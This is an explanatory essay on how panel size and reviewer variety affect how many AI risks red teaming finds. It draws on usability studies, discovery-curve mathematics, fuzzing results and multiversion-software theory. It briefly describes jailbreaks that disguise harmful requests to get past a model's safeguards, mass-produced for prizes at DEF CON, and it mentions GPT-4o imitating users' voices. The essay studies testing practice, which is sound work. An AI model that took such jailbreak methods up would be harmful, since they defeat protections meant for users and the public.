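# Do larger and more varied panels of reviewers find more AI risks, or mostly the same ones?

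## What counts as finding more risks?

AI companies and many people outside them look for ways AI systems could cause harm. A chatbot might leak a customer's private details, give dangerous medical advice, help someone make a weapon or treat some groups of users worse than others. Developers cannot foresee every harm, partly because people use general-purpose systems in settings the developers never considered. So developers ask others to look, and have to decide how many to ask and whom. A *reviewer* is any person, team or AI model that examines a system and reports problems, and a *panel* is all the reviewers who examine the same system.

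Much of this work is called *red teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave badly to find its faults before others do. The term comes from the US military, which used it in the 1960s for teams that played the part of the Soviet Union. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined the AI version broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six red-teaming exercises, mostly at AI companies, and found no shared practice on whom to invite, what to look for or what to publish. Some exercises used handpicked experts in fields such as medicine or national security, others used crowds from online work platforms or public events, and some used language models to attack the system.

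*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that OpenAI employees generally first decide where to look for risks, and outside experts then narrow or widen the search. The company chooses these experts to suit the system being tested. It gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and signs of power-seeking for the language model GPT-4, but focused more on misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3.

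A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders, whom nobody has selected, for faults they report. Usually only the first person to report each fault is paid. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, organisers tried a two-day version on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people took part, filed 200 reports and won $7,400 in total.

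AI models now work as reviewers too. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten models look for bugs in 20 software projects, and a single pass over all 20 produced between about 2,000 and 8,400 reports. Nobody can use a list that long without first working out which reports are real and which repeat each other. These were bugs in ordinary code, but reports of AI risks have to be sorted in the same way.

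Reviewers of AI systems mostly report *flaws*. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviour that would let a system violate a policy, written or unwritten, on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw need not have hurt anyone yet. When it does, the paper calls the event an *incident*.

### Noticing, recognising and rating

People often use "finding risks" to mean several different jobs. The first is to get the system to misbehave, or at least to notice when it does. For instance, red teamers testing the speech feature of OpenAI's GPT-4o found cases in which the model answered in an imitation of the user's voice.

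Somebody then has to recognise the behaviour as a harm, which can be difficult. Ahmad and colleagues describe how, after a campaign, staff check whether any company policy covers each example and, if none does, decide whether to write one. The judges at DEF CON had similar trouble because some answers were harmless or dangerous depending on why the user wanted them, and some depictions of religious figures are illegal in one country but welcome in another.

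Reviewers who find a problem must still judge how bad it is and how often it will occur. OpenAI commonly has its red teamers assign a risk level to each finding. People with the same evidence can still disagree widely on such ratings, as usability researchers, who study where people get stuck when they use software, have known since the 1990s. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same videotapes of people using a program. Each evaluator then picked the ten most severe problems from the combined list of 93, and no problem appeared in all four top tens.

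An extra reviewer helps with these jobs in different ways. For noticing, one success is enough, so if the fortieth reviewer triggers a leak that the first thirty-nine missed, the panel has found it. For rating, the fortieth reviewer adds one more opinion about a problem already on the list, which may steady the average but doesn't make the list longer. Recognition is somewhere in between, because a new reviewer might see the harm in an answer that everyone else accepted, or might just raise a false alarm.

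How a panel combines its reviewers' work also matters. *Pooling* keeps every reviewer's findings, while *averaging* combines their judgments into one number or verdict. Suppose one reviewer in five finds that a chatbot leaks medical records and scores the danger 10 out of 10, while the other four, who never saw the leak, score it 0. The average is 2, so the leak ranks near the bottom of the list, and a majority vote would remove it entirely. Averaging makes sense later, once all five have looked at the evidence and want a common view of how serious the leak is.

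Pooling reviewers' reports also pools their mistakes. Paina and colleagues measured this for their AI reviewers by giving a sample of the reported bugs to a panel of AI judges. Two models judged each bug, and two more judged the ones on which the first two disagreed. Among reports that matched no bug the projects' own maintainers had fixed, the judges upheld 84%. For three of the models that had searched for bugs, the share of valid reports was lower, between 64% and 73%. A pooled list is therefore longer partly because it contains more errors, and someone has to check the reports before counting them.

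### A panel of three

Suppose a hospital plans to offer its patients a chatbot and asks a pharmacist, a security tester and a translator to look for harms. Each files four correct reports.

| What the chatbot does | Pharmacist | Security tester | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends too large a dose for a child | ✓ | | |
| Overlooks a dangerous combination of two drugs | ✓ | | |
| Reveals another patient's prescriptions | ✓ | ✓ | |
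| Cites a medical study that does not exist | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Reveals another patient's address | | ✓ | |
| Explains how to make a poison if the user claims to be writing a novel | | ✓ | |
| Explains how to make a poison if the request is in code | | ✓ | |
| Recommends too large a dose when asked in Spanish | | | ✓ |
| Explains how to make a poison when asked in Spanish | | | ✓ |
| Reveals another patient's appointments | | | ✓ |

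That makes 12 reports in total. Two of the problems are on two lists each, so the panel has 10 *distinct findings*, counting each problem once however many reviewers report it. The other eight are *singletons*, meaning that exactly one reviewer reported them. A high share of singletons suggests that more problems remain to be found, and statisticians use the number of singletons to estimate how many problems a panel has missed.

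*Overlap* is the share of two reviewers' combined findings that both reported. The pharmacist and the security tester have seven distinct findings between them and share one, so their overlap is 1/7, or 14%. The figure is the same for the pharmacist and the translator. The security tester and the translator share nothing, and the average over the three pairs comes to 10%. Usability researchers call this measure any-two agreement and write it as

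a / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of problems both people found, and b and c are the numbers that only one or only the other found. Lewis and Sauro, in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, give a real case. One evaluator listed 14 problems and another listed 17, with 10 on both lists, so the overlap was 10/21, or 48%.

The formula has no term for the problems that both people missed, because nobody knows how many there are. This is why Lewis and Sauro switch to another measure, *kappa*, when people sort a fixed set of items into categories. They can then count the items that both people left out of a category and correct for chance agreement. Kappa is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

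A *discovery curve* plots the number of distinct findings against the number of reviewers. If the hospital's reviewers join in the order of the table, the curve runs 4, 7, 10. (A different order can change the middle figure, so it is best to average over all orders.) The second and third reviewers each add three problems, so a manager looking at this curve would probably hire a fourth.

### When are two reports the same?

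The count above treats two reports as the same only if they describe the same behaviour in the same circumstances. An engineer might instead treat them as the same if one repair would fix both. If the three privacy leaks all arise because the chatbot never checks who is asking, they are one problem that all three reviewers found. A hospital director might group the reports into still broader topics: medication errors, privacy leaks, invented sources and help with poisons. The choice of grouping changes nearly everything one would want to learn about the panel from the same 12 reports.

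| | Same behaviour | Same repair | Same topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Singletons | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Average overlap | 10% | 22% | 50% |
| Discovery curve | 4, 7, 10 | 4, 6, 8 | 3, 4, 4 |

The translator looks as useful as the security tester under the narrow rule, which also makes the panel look too small. Under the broad rule, the translator adds nothing and the hospital needed only two people. Someone arguing for or against larger panels could therefore strengthen their case considerably just by choosing how to group the reports.

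Usability researchers have struggled with this problem, which they call *matching*, for decades. In *Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes* (2011), Woolrych, Hornbæk and colleagues point out that nearly all usability work involves merging separate reports into one master list, and that differences in how people merge them can badly distort comparisons between evaluation methods.

Hornbæk and Frøkjær ran the most direct test of what happens when different people match the same problems. Fifty novice evaluators ran usability tests, then compared the problems they had found, first individually and then in teams. Ten experts in human–computer interaction matched the same problems independently. Agreement between evaluators was about 40%, and was similar whether individuals, teams or experts did the matching. But the researchers found that the three groups "fundamentally disagree about which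 problems are similar".

The hospital example shows how both results can be true. One person might merge the three privacy leaks, while another might keep those separate and merge the three poison requests. Both would count eight distinct findings but give the engineers different lists. So a stable overlap figure does not show that people agree on what the problems are. Hornbæk and Frøkjær even dropped the assumption that a correct matching exists. That may be too strong for cases where a single repair clearly settles whether findings match. But inexperience cannot explain their result, because they had the experts to compare with.

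The instructions people get for matching problems also affect the results. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), the same two researchers had 52 novices match one set of problems, each using one of four techniques. Some participants grouped problems that had similar solutions, some grouped them while setting priorities for the software's owner, and the rest used one of two published classification schemes. The techniques produced different numbers of groups and unique problems, and the groups contained different problems. Hertzum and Jacobsen's review *The evaluator effect* reports published overlap figures for usability evaluators from 5% to 65%, and some of that spread probably reflects how problems were matched more than differences between evaluators.

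The number of risks on a panel's final list may also depend on whether reviewers merge their findings alone or together. In Hvannberg and Law's *Novice Evaluators' Behavior when Consolidating Usability Problems Individually or Collaboratively*, eight students removed duplicates alone and then, a week later, merged their lists in pairs. The odds that a problem stayed a separate entry instead of being merged into another were about one-fourteenth as high in pairs as when students worked alone. The study was small, and pairs presumably had more real duplicates to merge because they were combining two people's lists. Still, a panel that merges its findings in a meeting could well end up with a shorter list than one that leaves the job to one person.

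People agree well when the categories are broad. Andre and colleagues had ten experts classify 15 usability problems at six increasingly fine levels of detail. According to MeasuringU's *Frameworks for Classifying UI Problems*, agreement (kappa) was 0.978 at the broadest level, 0.719 at the fifth, and only 0.299 at the finest. But engineers often need the fine detail, because a problem labeled only "privacy problem" is hard to repair.

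One reviewer's entry can also match several of another's. A radiologist may write "moderate bilateral pleural effusions", meaning fluid around both lungs, where a colleague lists the right and left sides separately. *RadMatch* (2026), a method for comparing radiology reports, therefore lets an entry match more than one entry in the other report. If a panel allowed only one-to-one matches, it would count one of the colleague's two entries as a finding that only the colleague made, even though both doctors saw the same thing.

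A written rule for deciding when two findings match makes the counts much more repeatable. Paina and colleagues had an AI judge count two bugs as a match if fixing the underlying cause of one would also fix the other. On a set of findings with 67 expert-confirmed matches, the judge caught an average of 97.6% of them over five runs, and 98.8% of the matches it reported were correct. A different rule would have produced different counts just as reliably.

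The repair rule is harder to apply to a language model, where there may be no faulty line of code and retraining can change many behaviours at once. At DEF CON, the judges had to decide what to count while the competition was running. Many participants submitted *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past the safeguards. Each prompt showed only that the model had failed once, but the judges wanted evidence of systematic failure. They introduced a $50 prize for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for demonstrations of a wider pattern. Participants then began to mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying for them. If the judges had kept counting prompts, the apparent number of risks would have been far higher, with hardly any new knowledge about OLMo.

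Outside a single event, there is no common rule. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 channels through which people report AI flaws and incidents, and found that their categories differ. Google's form sorts reports by type of flaw, one of OpenAI's by type of harm, and Mozilla's by the attacker's tactic. The form at CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, has no such categories. The same jailbreak could therefore be recorded differently on each of the four forms.

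## How fast should findings grow as reviewers are added?

Once a panel has settled when two reports count as the same, it can draw a discovery curve and judge whether another reviewer is worth hiring. The simplest way to predict the curve's shape uses one number, the *detection probability* p, which is the chance that one reviewer, drawn from a given pool, finds a given problem. Assume for now that p is the same for every problem and that reviewers work independently, so whether one reviewer finds a problem does not affect whether another does.

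A single reviewer misses a given problem with probability 1 − p, and n independent reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The share of problems that at least one of them finds is therefore, on average,

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a system has 100 problems and p is 0.30. The first reviewer finds 30 of them. The second also finds 30, but nine of those are already on the list, so the list grows by 21. The third adds about 15. Each reviewer adds 70% of what the previous one added, so five reviewers find 83 problems, ten find 97, and the twentieth adds almost nothing.

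### How five users came to be enough

Usability researchers popularized this formula. In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, Nielsen and Molich (1990) had between 34 and 77 non-experts inspect each of four designs and list possible usability problems. The average person found only 51% of the known problems in the easiest design and 20% in the hardest, but the pooled lists of three to five people covered the problems fairly well. One reason was that weak evaluators sometimes found hard problems and strong ones sometimes missed easy ones.

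Nielsen and Landauer then fitted the formula to 11 studies in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (1993). In five studies, observers watched people use a program, and in six, evaluators inspected a design. The curves fitted well, but p ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, with a mean of 0.31. Five reviewers would find 47% of the problems at the lowest p and 99% at the highest. Some of the variation came from the reviewers' expertise. Three groups inspected the same telephone banking system, and p was 0.21 for non-specialists, 0.38 for usability specialists and 0.58 for usability specialists who also knew that kind of system well.

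The two researchers also estimated how many reviewers are worth paying for. In their medium-sized example, an inspection costs $4,000 to set up plus $600 per reviewer, and each problem found is worth $15,000. With average values for the number of problems (41) and p (0.31), the ratio of benefits to costs peaks at about four reviewers. The ratio then falls, but each reviewer up to the sixteenth still adds more than $600 in benefits. Stopping near four therefore makes sense if the money saved could go toward testing the next version, and 16 makes sense if this is the only version to test.

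In this model, the best panel size grows much more slowly than the stakes. The best number of evaluators is nine for a small project, where finding a problem is worth $1,000, and 21 for a very large one, where finding a problem is worth $200,000 and testing costs twice as much. Under the formula, twenty people find nearly all the problems, so even a very valuable discovery can't justify adding many more.

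Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, applied this result to web design. If each user has a 31% chance of revealing any given problem (p = 0.31), five users reveal about 85% of the problems and 15 reveal nearly all. But Nielsen advised designers who could afford 15 users to run three tests of five and fix the design after each, because a redesign may not fix the old problems and may introduce new ones. For a site with very different groups of users, such as children and parents, Nielsen recommended testing three or four people from each group.

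Many readers dropped the conditions attached to the five-user figure and treated advice on spreading a small budget over several tests as a general claim about how much five people find. *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption* (Borsci, Macredie and colleagues, 2013) examined 50 later publications that cited the 1993 paper. Of these, 31 simply adopted the five-user rule, often while acknowledging its limits, and 19 criticised it. Researchers in fields such as healthcare and car engineering also used the rule.

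That claim did badly in a test described in Perfetti's *Eight is Not Enough*, in which 18 people shopped for CDs on a music website. They ran into 247 obstacles. By Perfetti's account, the first five users revealed only 35% of these, and some serious problems first appeared with late users. Perfetti's team estimated that the site had more than 600 problems and that finding them all would take 90 tests. That works out at about five new problems per further test, so 90 tests would be too few if new problems became scarcer along the way. Perfetti attributes the difference from earlier studies to the task. No two shoppers wanted the same product or approached the site in the same way, whereas users of ordinary software have fewer things they can do.

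The share of problems found also depends on which users happen to be picked. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (Faulkner, 2003) tested 60 users and then drew random sets of them. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems, and others only 55%. The worst set of ten found 80%, and the worst set of 20 found 95%. A company runs its test once, with one set of people, so it can't know whether it drew a good set. According to Borsci and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration used Faulkner's study when it drafted guidance recommending 15 users for tests of medical devices.

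### Easy problems and hard ones

A low average p is easy to make up for, at least in principle, by hiring more reviewers. Differences in p between problems are more serious because they change the shape of the curve.

Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems are easier to find than others, but they argued that a single formula would still work because independent streams of random events (*Poisson processes*) add up to another Poisson process. That is true of the total number of reports, including repeats, but not of the number of distinct findings, because repeat reports of an easy problem don't add to it.

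If each problem i has its own detection probability pᵢ, the expected number of distinct findings from n reviewers is the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n over all the problems. For a given average pᵢ and at least two reviewers, this sum is largest when all the pᵢ are equal. The simple formula therefore gives the highest expected number of findings for that average, and the number is lower whenever some problems are harder to find than others.

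The loss can be very large. For example, 100 problems still have an average p of 0.30 if half of them have p = 0.58 and the other half have p = 0.02.

| Reviewers | Found if every problem has p = 0.30 | Found if half have 0.58 and half 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 51 | 43 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 97 | 59 |
| 20 | almost 100 | 67 |
| 100 | 100 | 93 |

Five reviewers find nearly all of the easy problems and about five of the hard ones. After that, each added reviewer finds, on average, less than one new problem from the hard half.

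Worse, the manager can't tell from the early results that many problems remain. Nielsen and Landauer give a shortcut for estimating p and the total number of problems from the average number found by one reviewer and by two, though they caution that estimates from so few people are rough. With the mixed problems, those averages are 30 and 43, which give p = 0.56 and a total of 53 problems. Five reviewers then find 54, so the manager concludes that they have found everything, although 46 problems remain.

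Unequal detection also changes how many reviewers are worth hiring. If finding a problem is worth $15,000 and each reviewer costs $600, it pays to hire 19 reviewers when every problem has p = 0.30, but 160 with the mixed problems. A more valuable discovery justifies a longer search for the problems in the hard half.

Real data look more like the mixed case. Law and Hvannberg, in *Analysis of Combinatorial User Effect in International Usability Tests*, tested a website for sharing teaching materials on 17 people in four countries and counted 88 problems, with an average detection probability of 0.14. If all the problems had been equally easy to find, between 19 and 25 of the 88 should have turned up with exactly one user. In fact 41 did. There were also too many problems at the other extreme: eight turned up with six or more users, where equal rates would predict one or two. (The office software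 in Nielsen and Landauer's own collection shows the same surplus of singletons, 76 out of 145.)

Critics of the five-user rule have used these data to show how wrong the simple formula can be. It implies that the 17 users missed about eight problems and that 11 users would be enough to find 80% of all the problems. A model that lets detection probability vary between problems fits the data better. It implies that the users missed about 74 problems, nearly as many as they found, and that finding 80% would take 56 users (90% interval 37 to 165). That interval is too wide for the better model to give a fixed number of reviewers, so a team that needs to find nearly everything has to keep adding reviewers and estimating how many problems remain.

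The five-user rule is still sensible if it is limited to the more obvious problems. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* applies it only to problems that affect more than a third of users. Five people find about 85% of these and just a few of the rest.

### Long tails

Problems usually range from a few that nearly everyone finds, through more that only some people find, to a large number that hardly anyone finds. Statisticians call this last group a *long tail*.

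For large panels, the shape of the discovery curve depends on the tail of problems that any one reviewer is unlikely to find. Suppose the number of problems with a detection probability above x is proportional to x^(−a), where a is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, for instance, ten times as many problems have a detection probability above one in 10,000 as above one in 100. A panel of n reviewers will find most of the problems whose detection probability is well above 1/n and few of those well below it, so its findings grow roughly in line with the number of problems above 1/n, which is proportional to n^a.

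Under this rule, doubling the panel always multiplies the findings by 2^a, which is 41% more findings if a is 0.5 and 62% more if a is 0.7. If a is 0.5 and one reviewer finds ten problems, four reviewers find 20, 16 find 40 and 100 find 100. The hundredth reviewer adds only half a problem, far less than the first reviewer's ten but far more than the simple formula would predict. The curve keeps rising until the panel reaches the end of the tail and has no natural stopping point before then, so someone has to decide whether half a problem justifies adding another reviewer.

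The same mathematics applies when AI models attempt a set of tasks repeatedly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts by a family of small language models at 128 mathematics problems. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as (1 − p)^n implies. But the average across all the problems improved much more slowly, following a power law, because the models had a tiny chance of success per attempt on a few problems. After many attempts, nearly all the remaining failures came from those few.

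Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that the share of problems still unsolved after n attempts falls like n^(−b) when the density of problems with a success rate near p is proportional to p^(b − 1) for small p, and, under mild conditions, only then. With b = 0.5, doubling the number of attempts removes just 29% of the remaining failures. The slow improvement after many attempts therefore depends entirely on how many very hard problems there are, and the average success rate on a first attempt is a poor guide to that.

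Findings grow even more slowly in software testing. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds random inputs to other software to try to make it crash. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time, and calculated what more machines would have achieved. More machines would find the same bugs much faster. One machine needed almost six hours to crash 166 of the programs, and 512 machines would need less than a minute. But each doubling of the machines added only about the same number of new bugs as the doubling before. If going from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million finds five new bugs, finding another five would take about 250 million machines.

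Both results follow from the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n. For any one bug, doubling the machines roughly doubles the chance of discovery until that chance gets close to one. But if the bugs fall into batches of about the same size, each half as easy to find as the one before, then each doubling makes the next batch likely to be found. Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 bugs spread out this way and got nearly the same curve as in their experiments. They point out that the law fails if all bugs are equally hard to find or if only one is left.

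These estimates may overstate the benefit of adding many reviewers. Böhme and Falk assumed that machines could share what they learned instantly and at no cost. Even so, on three of the six programs they studied for longest, progress on one measure was slower than a fixed gain per doubling. But their machines all ran the same fuzzer, whereas two human reviewers differ at least a little in what they know and try.

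The difference between finding known faults and finding new ones matters when someone wants to show that a large panel works. Suppose a company plants 20 faults in a chatbot and reports that 200 reviewers found them all in an afternoon, while 20 reviewers had needed two weeks. That would be good evidence that the larger panel is faster, but weak evidence that it finds many more faults that nobody knew about.

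Nobody has settled which of these curves fits language model failures. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that, within one field of use, the number of known failure types grows at most logarithmically with the number of failures observed. That would be the fuzzing pattern, in which each doubling adds a fixed number of new findings. But the paper offers this as a postulate and notes that the decisive measurement, counting the types found in samples of increasing size, is still missing.

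### Rare and severe risks

People who worry about a catastrophic failure care more about whether the panel finds that failure than about the share of all problems it finds. If each reviewer has a probability p of finding a given risk, a panel needs about 3/p reviewers, when p is small, for a 95% chance that at least one finds it. A risk with p = 0.30 requires nine reviewers, one with p = 0.02 requires 149, and one with p = 0.001 requires about 3,000. A panel of 20 has only a 2% chance of finding the last of these, even if it finds every other risk.

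In usability testing, severe problems tend to be easier to find than average. In Law and Hvannberg's study, severe problems had an average detection probability of 0.21, against 0.10 for minor ones. Even so, five of the 23 severe problems each turned up with only one of the 17 users, and the researchers calculated that a panel of five would have found just 68% of the severe problems.

This evidence probably makes AI testing look easier than it is. A usability problem is often severe because it stops ordinary people from doing what they came to do, so testing with ordinary people reveals it. An AI system might help with a weapon only when someone asks the right sequence of technical questions, and most testers wouldn't know what to ask or whether the answer was correct. For a typical tester, p could therefore be close to zero even if the potential harm is enormous.

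A problem this hard to find may hardly ever hurt anyone. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) argue in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that a company about to release software should ask how likely users are to encounter an undiscovered defect, and that the number of defects left is a poor guide to this. Ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. For many minor faults, this is a good reason to stop testing before finding them all.

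It is a weaker reason when the harm is severe and the system is widely used. If a chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will happen about ten times a day. Attackers, unlike a random sample of users, also search for rare failures on purpose, and once one of them finds a prompt that works, others can copy it.

The recommended panel size can change a great deal when the cost of missed errors is taken into account. In *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective*, Caron, Vandewalle and colleagues weighed the cost of each further participant against the expected loss from errors that testing would miss in a needle-free device that injects adrenaline. After testing 20 participants, they estimated that they would need 100 in total, and later results showed that they could stop at 90. That is six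 times the 15 users in the draft US guidance, and the device has far fewer uses than a general-purpose AI system.

For the rarest risks, though, adding more of the same reviewers is a poor strategy. Raising each reviewer's chance of finding a given risk from 0.001 to 0.02 cuts the panel needed for a 95% chance of finding it from about 3,000 reviewers to 149. Böhme and Falk similarly recommend building smarter fuzzers over buying more machines. AISLE, a security company with a commercial interest in the matter, adds in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that every improvement in tools, including each new AI model, makes some bugs findable for the first time and exposes a new tail of bugs that are still hard to find.

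Reviewers of AI systems can raise p with, for instance, more time, better tools or fuller access to the system. Expertise can help as much as adding reviewers. At the rates that Nielsen and Landauer found for the banking system, two people who knew both usability and that kind of system would find about the same share of its problems as seven non-specialists. If nobody in the pool has the knowledge to recognise a particular risk, p is zero for that risk, and only reviewers from outside the pool can find it.

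## When does a varied panel beat a larger uniform one?

Reviewers from outside a pool may recognise problems that nobody inside it would, but they take places that stronger insiders could have filled. The mathematics for weighing these choices comes from engineers who wanted extremely reliable software for uses such as flight control. They proposed that several teams write the same program separately and that all the versions run together, with a majority vote deciding the output. If the versions failed independently, two programs that each failed on one input in 1,000 would fail together on one in a million.

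Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by separate teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never spoke to each other. This happens because some inputs are harder to handle than others. When one program fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

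The same argument applies to reviewers. Let mᵢ be the chance that a reviewer from some pool misses problem i, so mᵢ = 1 − pᵢ. Two reviewers from that pool who work separately both miss the problem with probability mᵢ². On average, the share of problems that both miss is

E[m²] = (E[m])² + Var(m),

where E is the average over all the problems and Var(m), the variance, measures how much the miss rates differ from problem to problem. Independence would predict just (E[m])². Because a variance is never negative, two reviewers from one pool jointly miss at least that many problems, and they miss exactly that many only if every problem is equally hard to find. That is why two reviewers missed 57 of the 100 problems in the earlier example of easy and hard problems, when equal difficulty would have left only 49.

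Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how often programmers make the same mistakes, so they used assumed figures. In one example, each program failed on an average of two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. But if as many as 10% of programmers failed on the hardest inputs, the vote would need 17 programs to be as reliable.

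A majority vote can become less accurate as the panel grows. Suppose 60% of the reviewers in a pool would accept a certain harmful answer as safe. A single reviewer is wrong 60% of the time, the majority vote of a panel of three is wrong 65% of the time, and that of a panel of 21 is wrong 83% of the time. If the panel pools its findings instead, one objection is enough to flag the answer, and the chance that all 21 accept it is about one in 46,000. Shared mistakes therefore harm a panel that votes much more than one that keeps every finding.

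### Drawing on two pools

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. For one reviewer from pool A and one from pool B, the share of problems that both miss is

E[m_A m_B] = E[m_A] E[m_B] + Cov(m_A, m_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two pools tend to find the same problems hard. If the problems that are hard for one pool tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independence predicts, which two reviewers from a single pool can never do.

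Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied this result to the search for faults in a single program in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They conceded that negative covariance may be unlikely among separately written programs, but thought it more plausible among different fault-finding methods.

Littlewood and colleagues took their data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling. Psychologists recruited 88 computer science students and trained half of them to check a program's code and the other half to test what the program did. The students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs, and the analysis covered 27 checkers and 36 testers. The students worked alone, so Littlewood's team calculated how well pairs would do from the miss rates for each fault.

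| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In both programs, a checker and a tester would miss fewer faults than two checkers or two testers. The covariance was negative only in Program 2, so a mixed pair can be best even when the two pools find somewhat similar problems hard. Much of the benefit came from faults in the code for certain train routes. Checkers missed 70% of these faults and testers missed 29%, while checkers missed 33% of the other faults and testers missed 55%. The size of the benefit in real projects is uncertain because the reviewers were students and there were only 16 planted faults.

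A little algebra gives a more general result:

E[m_A m_B] = ½(E[m_A²] + E[m_B²]) − ½E[(m_A − m_B)²].

The first term on the right is the average miss rate of the two uniform pairs. The second subtracts a quantity that is never negative, so a pair with one reviewer from each pool always does at least as well as that average, and its advantage grows as the pools' miss rates differ more on individual problems. A manager who can't tell which pool is better therefore has a good reason to hire from both. If the two uniform pairs are equally good, the mixed pair beats both unless the pools have identical miss rates on every problem. Littlewood and colleagues also show that when several methods are equally good in this sense, spreading the effort as evenly as possible is best.

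If one pool is much stronger, a mixed pair can miss more faults than two reviewers from that pool. Littlewood and colleagues give a case in which half of the faults involve train routes. They calculate that two testers would miss 19.2% of the faults and a mixed pair 19.4%. But this calculation treats all faults of one type as equally hard, which makes uniform pairs look better than they are. If the faults of each type vary in difficulty as much as they did in the experiment, two testers would miss about 23%, and the mixed pair would miss fewer.

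### Four pharmacists, or two and two?

The difference can be much bigger for larger panels. Suppose the hospital's chatbot has 50 medical problems and 50 security problems. Each pharmacist finds any given medical problem with probability 0.4 and any given security problem with probability 0.02. These probabilities are reversed for security testers, so every reviewer finds 21 problems on average.

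| Reviewers | Found by pharmacists only | Found by half pharmacists, half security testers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 41 |
| 4 | 47 | 65 |
| 6 | 53 | 80 |
| 10 | 59 | 93 |
| 20 | 67 | more than 99 |

Four pharmacists find about 47 problems, while two pharmacists and two testers find about 65. The hospital would need 19 pharmacists to match the mixed panel. The first ten pharmacists find nearly all the medical problems, and each one after that adds less than one security problem.

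Most of the benefit of varying the panel comes from the first outsider. Replacing one of the four pharmacists with a security tester raises the total from 47 to 61, and replacing a second adds only four more. Adding a fifth pharmacist instead would raise the total to just 51.

The outsider doesn't have to be very good. A beginner who finds only 11% of the security problems and 2% of the medical ones would find six or seven problems alone, compared with a pharmacist's 21. A hospital that ranked applicants by how many problems each found alone would choose a fourth pharmacist over the beginner, but a panel of three pharmacists and the beginner finds slightly more than a panel of four pharmacists.

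These results depend on how many problems of each kind there are. If 95 of the 100 problems were medical, four pharmacists would find 83 and the evenly split panel would still find 65. The evenly split panel finds fewer problems than four pharmacists once more than about 73 are medical, and replacing just one pharmacist with a security tester stops helping at about 81. The hospital won't know the mix in advance, so it has to guess which kinds of problem the chatbot is likely to have.

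The number of problems found may also be the wrong thing to maximise. Littlewood and colleagues prove similar results when each fault is weighted by how often it makes the program fail, and a hospital could similarly weight problems by expected harm. If five of 100 problems are security flaws that would expose every patient's records, they might justify hiring a security tester even though the other 95 are medical.

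Pharmacists and testers may both be unable to find some of the problems. A varied panel can find a problem only if at least one of its members can. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice only in Vietnamese, and none of the pharmacists or testers speaks it, no combination of them will help.

### Does diversity trump ability?

Hong and Page (2004) make a much better-known argument for variety in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between the 20 top scorers and 20 people picked at random. They argue that the random group can do better, and sum this up as "diversity trumps ability".

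In their model, each solver starts from some possible solution to a problem, such as an engine design, looks for a better one and eventually gets stuck. Another member of the group then continues from there, until nobody can improve the solution any further. Their theorem rests on these main assumptions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
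- Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page prove that, for suitable group sizes, a random group beats a group of the best performers. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson, 2014) explains the proof with dice. Suppose each face of a die represents a different problem solver, and each throw selects a copy of the solver on that face. A group selected by 50 throws almost certainly contains all six solvers, and a group with all six always reaches the best solution. The 50 best performers from 10,000 throws, however, will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver. These copies get stuck in the same places, so together they do no better than one.

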